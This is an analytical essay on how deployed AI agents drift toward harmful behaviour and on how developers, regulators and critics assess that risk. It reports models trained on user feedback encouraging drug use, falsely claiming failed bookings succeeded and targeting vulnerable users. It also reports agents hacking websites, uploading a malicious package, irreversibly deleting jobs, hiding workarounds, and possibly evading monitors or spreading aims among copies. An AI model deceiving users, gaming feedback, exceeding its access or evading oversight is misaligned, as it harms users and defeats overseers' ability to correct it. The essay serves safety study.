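In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained a model over several rounds on conversations with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with safety training. In each round they collected conversations with the latest version, labelled the ones that pleased or displeased the user most, and trained the model on those labels. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

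The experiments covered four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The other two involved advice about risky choices and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training rounds and became more extreme. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour.

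The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved properly with everyone else. For a service with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be ten million people. This model scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even when every user was gameable, the scores often did not change.

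Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Travellers would discover a false booking by the time they reached the airport, but those talked out of booking may never realise that anything went wrong.

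The experiment used small models from 2024, and language models played all the users. In the risky-advice setting, the simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The simulated population also did not change between rounds. Real users might grow more dependent on an assistant that encourages them, or stop using it, and this experiment can't show which.

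A developer could create a similar incentive for the office agent by training it on whether managers complain. Managers wouldn't complain about a split bill until somebody read the payment records, so the agent would receive the same approval as for an honest payment, and sooner. Managers who check the records would give more accurate feedback, but the agent might learn to recognize them.

### Do fixes remove flaws or hide them?

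Instead of training on general approval, developers can train on specific failures, as OpenAI did after turning its long-running model's failures into evaluations. OpenAI argues that a useful evaluation should match the type and length of tasks the model meets in real use. Evaluations built from incidents do this better than invented ones because they use situations the system has actually reached. These situations resemble the ones DAgger collects, although nobody has labelled every step.

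In July 2026 Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what had happened, but criticised the remedy. He argues that repeated releases help if the developer uses them to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who merely patches each visible symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". In his view the underlying problem was that the model put finishing its task above its instructions and what the user plainly wanted. Better memory for instructions and better monitoring would reduce the number of successful violations without removing the model's reason for attempting them. He thinks continuing to train such a model could teach it to hide its misalignment, and that the right response may be to abandon the training run, though he admits that this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard.

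Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 flaws and monitoring can detect 50 of them. The developer tries to fix those 50, but one fix in ten only teaches the model to do the same thing where monitoring can't detect it. Recorded incidents fall to zero, and 55 hidden flaws remain. The model is safer because 45 flaws are gone, but its incident record no longer gives any information about the rest. If the developer responds to the clean record by using the model ten times as much, and harm rises in proportion to use, total harm will be about five and a half times what it was before the fixes.

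So patching can reduce a model's flaws and still make a deployment more dangerous. The argument depends on how often a fix hides a fault instead of removing it. The booking assistant shows that a fix can hide a fault, though in the same study the filter reduced harmful behaviour in several other settings without this effect. OpenAI saw safer behaviour in real use after its fixes, which suggests that they helped beyond the exact cases it trained on. However, OpenAI gives no figures and can count only the violations it detects.

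A developer could test whether retraining corrects the drift by keeping some known failures out of training. If a model trained on half of them also improves on the other half, the fix has probably reached a common cause, but if it improves only on the half it was trained on, the developer has patched symptoms. The test is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has found, because they may differ from the known ones in whatever way kept them hidden.

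Drift makes patching harder because retraining changes what the system does, which in turn changes its later inputs. Suppose the office agent's developer trains it never to split a bill. The new version may then leave large bills unpaid, and its notes will fill with late fees and supplier complaints that the old version's notes did not contain. The developer has to run the retrained agent for another ninety days to see how it responds to these new notes.

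### Models that learn while in use

Companies now normally test a fixed model before releasing it, and if they retrain it, they can test the new version. In continual learning, a model's weights change while it is in use. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this leaves safety testing without the fixed model it depends on. Evaluators test a model M, but users soon interact with M′, then M″ and so on.

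The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In tests before release, it refuses to write malicious software. After release, some programmers object to its refusals, and most of them have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who object are usually honest, and it refuses less often. After thousands of conversations, the test result is out of date, even though nobody attacked the assistant.

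Performativity could make this worse. Suppose that at first 5 in 100 people who object have bad intentions. Once word spreads that objecting works, more such people will try it, and the share may rise to 20 in 100. The assistant's leniency has then changed who objects, and what it learned from earlier users is no longer true.

Drift in a model's weights is harder to correct than drift through notes. A company can delete a harmful line from the office agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. New learning can also overwrite old learning, including safety training, because the same weights hold both. Continuous testing is only a partial solution, because the model could learn from the tests and might learn to pass them instead of to be safe.

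Oxford AIGI suggests several safeguards, including logs of what the model learned, separate components for safety and for learning, and limits on how far the model may move from its tested state before evaluators must test it again. Such limits need a good measure of how far the model has moved. Limiting changes to the weights would work well if small changes in a model always led to small changes in its behaviour and its data, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues assume. The medical example shows how a threshold can let a small change in the model cause a large change in its behaviour or data. Researchers could instead check whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal are still intact, but Oxford AIGI acknowledges that mature methods for tracking them through learning don't exist.

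The post concedes that continual learning has not reached frontier models at scale and may be some way off. Until it does, a developer can test each new set of weights before releasing it, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. That update shows that retesting is not enough if the tests don't measure what has changed.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for this situation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and credit scoring. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must remove the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs, or reduce that risk "as far as possible", and must take suitable steps against any such feedback loops that remain. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, adds that monitoring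 after release helps providers deal with the risks of systems that keep learning.

The rule sets no numerical limit, so a developer could argue about what "as far as possible" requires. Perdomo and colleagues' condition would be one way to make the phrase precise, but a developer could meet it and still settle on a distorted result, as the video platform does when *s* is 0.5.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" in the legal sense when reading its own notes changes its behaviour in use. A broader sentence in the same article may cover such an agent, since it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside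 ordinary causes such as a hospital's new X-ray machine.

None of this binds developers yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028. An agent that pays invoices and books rooms would probably not count as high-risk, so the rule might never apply to it.

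## Which capabilities and scales of deployment would make the drift dangerous?

Most replies to the drift argument assume an agent like the one in the office. A manager can read its notes, the bank can usually reverse its payments, and the developer can run a retrained version for ninety days before releasing it. The replies would be less convincing for a system with more memory, longer tasks, more copies or more power. Seven conditions matter most, and each weakens a particular reply.

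### Memory and long runs

An agent that forgot everything at the end of each task could drift only as far as one task took it. Memory removes that limit, and correcting the drift then depends on somebody finding the harmful entry. The office manager can look for it in thirty days of plain sentences, but she would have little chance of finding it in the pooled notes of a thousand agents, and less in vector memory, which stores information as long lists of numbers. In the post on deployment-time spread for Redwood Research, Mallen expects developers to give AI systems more ways to keep information while in use, such as vector memory, access to material from much more of a company's work, and weights that keep updating.

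Long runs are harder to test in full before release. Before Anthropic let its staff use agents based on Claude Mythos Preview more widely, it ran a new 24-hour review for misalignment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The runs that worried Anthropic were long ones on a network, which were hard to test in 24 hours.

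In a 24-hour review, testers can watch thousands of one-hour tasks from start to finish by running them in parallel. They can't finish a week-long task unless they simulate the work faster than real time. According to Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview, staff often gave the model tasks lasting hours or a day, so some ordinary tasks were as long as the entire review. The case also supports releasing in stages, since the behaviour appeared while the company was watching.

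### Many instances that read one another's output

A bad habit formed by one copy of an agent can spread to other copies only if they read its notes, code or messages. How far it spreads depends on how many new copies read a faulty entry each day (*k*), the chance that a reader repeats the fault where others will read it (*q*), and how many days pass before somebody removes the entry (*d*). The product *R* = *kqd* is the average number of further copies that each faulty one affects, similar to the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections.

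The figures below are invented.

| Case | Readers a day | Chance of repeating | Days before removal | *R* | Spread from one faulty instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | Two instances in all, on average |
| More readers | 20 | 10% | 1 | 2 | Doubles every round |
| More persuasive entries | 5 | 40% | 1 | 2 | Doubles every round |
| Slower removal | 5 | 10% | 4 | 2 | Doubles every round |
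| All three up by 60% | 8 | 16% | 1.6 | 2.05 | Slightly more than doubles every round |

When *R* is below 1, the chain dies out after reaching 1/(1 − *R*) instances on average, including the original. When *R* is 2, the tenth round alone adds about 1,000. The case in the bottom row would be easy to miss because three moderate changes, none alarming by itself, together have as much effect as quadrupling one of them. The model leaves out people's reactions to a visible outbreak, so it describes only the early rounds.

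More users mean more starting points, whatever *R* is. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview being dishonest about having worked around an obstacle, or trying to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses. At that rate, a model that wrote a billion responses a day would produce up to 2,000 such cases. If each started a chain with *R* at 0.5, about 4,000 instances a day would be affected. With *R* at 2, the number of newly affected instances would double at each step, and this would soon matter much more than the number of starting points.

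Developers now build channels between agents on purpose. Anthropic's red team gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. The forum resembles the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised before they attacked Hugging Face, except that people set up the forum. Review by other agents could lower *q* by stopping errors, or raise it if the reviewers share the habits of the agent whose work they review.

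There is some direct evidence that bad habits pass between agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of live agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. In the eleven case studies, unsafe practices passed from one agent to another, and agents reported tasks as complete when they were not, which is the sort of false record a later instance would inherit. Selected cases can show that such transmission happens, but they can't be used to estimate *R*.

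### Long-term planning

Small failures should come before large ones if an agent takes opportunities as they arise. But an agent that planned over months might handle every small bill correctly until its manager raised its payment limit because of its clean record.

Planning would also give the drift a direction. An instance with a long-term aim could word its notes to lead later instances to share the aim and to make them more likely to pass it on. The objection that drift might just as easily make inputs safer would no longer apply.

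### Errors that nobody can undo

In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic calls monitoring after the event unsuitable for irreversible actions. For these, it relies on measures that block the action beforehand, and says their effectiveness varies by threat.

Mythos Preview has twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. The automatic monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because a later filter focused on other kinds of risk.

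Publishing something is also hard to reverse. In one of the security-test incidents that Anthropic later investigated, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. PyPI's operators can delete a package, but they can't remove it from computers that have already installed it. Similarly, if the office agent's manager let it send money abroad or destroy old records, correcting its notes afterwards would not bring back the money or the records.

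### Surroundings that are the system's own work

In the policing example, residents' reports limited the error because the software had not influenced those reports. A system that produces most of its own surroundings leaves fewer such independent records. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An agent that reads that code to learn how the company does things is mostly reading the work of earlier Claude instances.

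Claude also checks much of this work. In the period covered by the Mythos Preview report, a Claude model reviewed proposed code changes alongside human reviewers, and other Claude models graded and monitored Mythos Preview during its training and testing. Anthropic considered whether the models might cover for one another and thought it unlikely. Its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose without using any model's scores.

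Anthropic also says that no critical part of its research relied on Claude's work without human review, but it expects this to change as models become more reliable. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong for months has less reason to look closely, so a habit that got into the code at that stage could stay there for a long time.

### How rare misalignment could spread

Mallen argues that a model could pass its tests honestly, then develop a harmful aim in use and spread it. This scenario combines several of the conditions above. Mallen's example of an input that might produce such an aim is an unusually ambitious real-world task. The instance has far more computing power and influence within reach than it would in a test, so it may consider strategies it never considered before.

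Mallen thinks ambitious long-term aims are particularly likely to spread because they are "sticky": an instance with such an aim benefits when others work towards it too. Instances might pick up a behaviour without any planning, from code or text they share or from the public internet. An instance might also spread its behaviour deliberately, by setting up copies of itself outside anyone's control and then interfering with what other instances read or with the systems that run them.

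Mallen argues that drift could become dangerous with less capability than deceptive alignment requires. In deceptive alignment, a model that already has bad aims hides them during training and testing. If such a model had a 99.999% chance of hiding its aims in each of 300,000 independent tests, it would still reveal them about three times on average, with a 95% chance of revealing them at least once. A model whose bad aims haven't yet arisen has nothing to hide, so it can pass every test without any skill at deception.

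That advantage applies only before release. Afterwards, an instance that deliberately spreads an aim has to get past the same monitors as a deceiver, which takes planning, hacking and stealth skills that Mallen thinks current systems mostly lack. Unplanned copying needs much less skill, but Mallen expects the traits that spread this way among current models to be fairly harmless or easy to notice. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, reports sometimes seeing milder cases in his own work with Claude.

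The agents that attacked Hugging Face fall between the two. They recruited one another on purpose, mainly to succeed at a test, and hundreds joined without sharing any lasting ambition. Spread on that scale can therefore be explained without Mallen's account of sticky aims, although the account would help explain spread that continued after the test.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

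Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview has a section on this danger, and so does an earlier Anthropic risk report, under the same title. The Mythos section considers how unusual text that triggers misalignment, or a complex plan for causing a major incident, might get from one instance to many. It also applies to a single long session, in which the software replaces old context with summaries. Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that such information would not get far unnoticed:

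- Instances mostly communicate through text, such as code and internal messages, which automatic monitors or employees see.
- Recent models struggle to invent complex codes that a monitor would find hard to decipher.
- If a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it.
- The first attempt would probably fail to spread, or would cause misbehaviour that is easy to detect.
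- Devising ways round the monitors through outside channels would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually shows.

These reasons hold only while some of the conditions above are absent. Anthropic limits the conclusion to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair. It considers spread through the public internet a low risk partly because Mythos Preview was not very widely deployed. The argument also concerns information large or unusual enough to catch someone's attention, whereas the office agent's remark that "split payments clear faster" is four words long and looks like every other note in the file.

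In another part of the report, Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors more chances to catch it, and supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, and even then it is only about 37% for large *n*. The model is therefore more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

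The calculation is correct, but much of the result comes from cases in which the model never attacks. With *p* at 1/*n* and many opportunities, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks more than once 26% of the time. When it does attack, it attacks only once in 58% of cases. If only 0.1 attacks are expected over the whole period, that figure rises to 95%. Mallen's argument concerns rare misalignment, and a model that rarely attacks is the least likely to give a second warning by attacking again. If the aim spread, however, the attempts would no longer be independent. There would be more of them, which would make them easier to notice but harder to stop.

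Anthropic also tested its own audit by training a model to misbehave under conditions that its researchers considered plausible in real use. The audit missed the misbehaviour, but the company's monitoring caught it. Those conditions did not arise in Anthropic's internal use at the time, so Anthropic concluded that a flaw like this would do no harm unless internal use changed, for example because staff adopted a new tool. In Carlsmith's terms, a model with that flaw is practically aligned as long as its inputs stay the same.

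The report's overall assessment identifies such changes as the main remaining source of unknown, context-dependent misalignment. Its example is again new software that staff might start using, not a change that the model causes. Mallen agrees with what the section on spread concludes about Mythos Preview, but points out that the later assessments never refer to that section. Mallen wants Anthropic to treat spread as a separate risk pathway and to ask whether a model's motives will stay the same throughout deployment.

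### What later reports conclude

Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as very low in June 2026. Its July system card for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic raised the rating to low in its August Risk Report and gave Opus 5.5 the same rating in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The new rating therefore reflects doubt about the arguments more than a new finding about the models.

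The August report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic separates known misalignment from unknown misalignment. It also separates pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on particular inputs. For each type, the company considers the probability, the expected harm and the share of that harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent.

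Latent misalignment that drift brings out would be unknown and context-dependent. Anthropic rates the expected harm from this type as low, though it is less confident about this than about the pervasive type. It also thinks a model is highly unlikely to start misbehaving in use if it never showed the same kind of behaviour in training. That view directly contradicts Mallen's starting point. The post describes many of the report's arguments as hand-wavy.

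Much of the case depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If so, the absence of observed misconduct is good evidence that little has occurred. It is weaker evidence that misconduct won't start later, because a model that can't hide misconduct may still receive its first bad input next month.

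For reversible harm, Anthropic relies on four steps. A misbehaving model would try repeatedly, some attempts would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the harm. If each step held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context might be that the model is confident it isn't being tested, or has much to gain. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice such misalignment. In one of its evaluations, agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. The company found out only when it searched its records after the events at OpenAI. The Mythos Preview report had disclosed that routine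 monitoring did not cover most test runs, although the company logged most of them. Anthropic has since reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, extending its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

None of the other companies' documents that Mallen read discussed spread. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 also had no substantive analysis of loss of control in general. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave more relevant evidence, for instance about monitoring, and Meta's report on Muse Spark reached an overall judgement.

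### Would training on short tasks produce lasting ambitions?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that a model would acquire an ambitious long-term aim. Speaking for himself in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers use reinforcement learning on tasks of "a week or a month at most". He argued that a model trained this way should learn to raise its score however it can within that time, including by cheating, while taking over the world would help only with a much longer-term aim.

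Shah knows of no argument that rules out habits learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, but he doesn't think this should be the default prediction. He also expects people to see many of the problems in advance and work on them. He grants that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so developers' methods would have to keep working past that point.

The incidents of 2026 fit his prediction fairly well. Anthropic investigated its own agents' break-ins and found two recurring faults. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Neither fault requires a plan that extends beyond the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also mostly trying to satisfy a scorer.

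If Shah is right, deliberate spread is much less likely, because an instance whose only goal is a high score this week gains little from what other instances do next month. His argument is less reassuring about drift that doesn't require long-term goals. The office agent's only goal is to empty the day's queue, but its notes turn that goal into a habit that lasts ninety days, even though no instance planned that far ahead. An agent with only short-term goals can also do lasting damage if it can take an irreversible step while pursuing them.

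The premise that training tasks are short may not hold for long either. Going from a week to a year takes fewer than six doublings in task length, and OpenAI already describes models that work by themselves for days or even weeks in deployment, though their training tasks may differ in length. If developers begin to train models on tasks as long as the ones they assign in deployment, Shah's argument will give less reason to expect only short-term aims.

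### Where the conditions stood in late 2026

Several of the conditions already occur together inside AI companies, where agents work for a day or more, read one another's output and write much of the code around them. Anthropic's argument that this is safe depends heavily on the models' limited ability to plan and hide. An office agent that keeps notes but has small payment limits meets only the memory condition, so its drift could do much less damage. The thresholds in the last column follow from the arguments above.

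| Condition | Reply it weakens | Evidence by late 2026 | What would count as crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that outlasts a task | Operators can delete the drift | Agents carry text notes and summaries between sessions; Mallen expects vector memory and continual learning | People can no longer read everything that carries over |
| Long autonomous runs | Testers can sample whole runs | Tasks of hours or a day for Mythos Preview; days or even weeks for OpenAI's long-running models | Ordinary runs last longer than the longest test run |
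| Many instances reading one another's output | One copy's failure is a contained warning | 45 agents on Anthropic's forum; about 1,200 on the board that OpenAI's agents improvised | Each faulty instance leads to more than one other before anyone stops it (*R* above 1) |
| Long-term planning | Small failures come before large ones | Anthropic judged that evading its monitors through outside planning was beyond Mythos Preview's usual skill | In trials, a model waits for a good opportunity and hides its preparations from monitors |
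| Access to systems where errors cannot be undone | People can catch and correct failures | Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | An agent can take an irreversible step that no person or program has to approve |
| Surroundings that are mostly the system's own work | Independent records reveal the error | Claude writes a large majority of Anthropic's merged production code, as Benzinga reported | Only models of the same family check the work |
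| Number of users | Failures too rare to show in tests are too rare to matter | ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025; Mythos Preview was not widely deployed | A failure that testers would not expect to see once happens every day |
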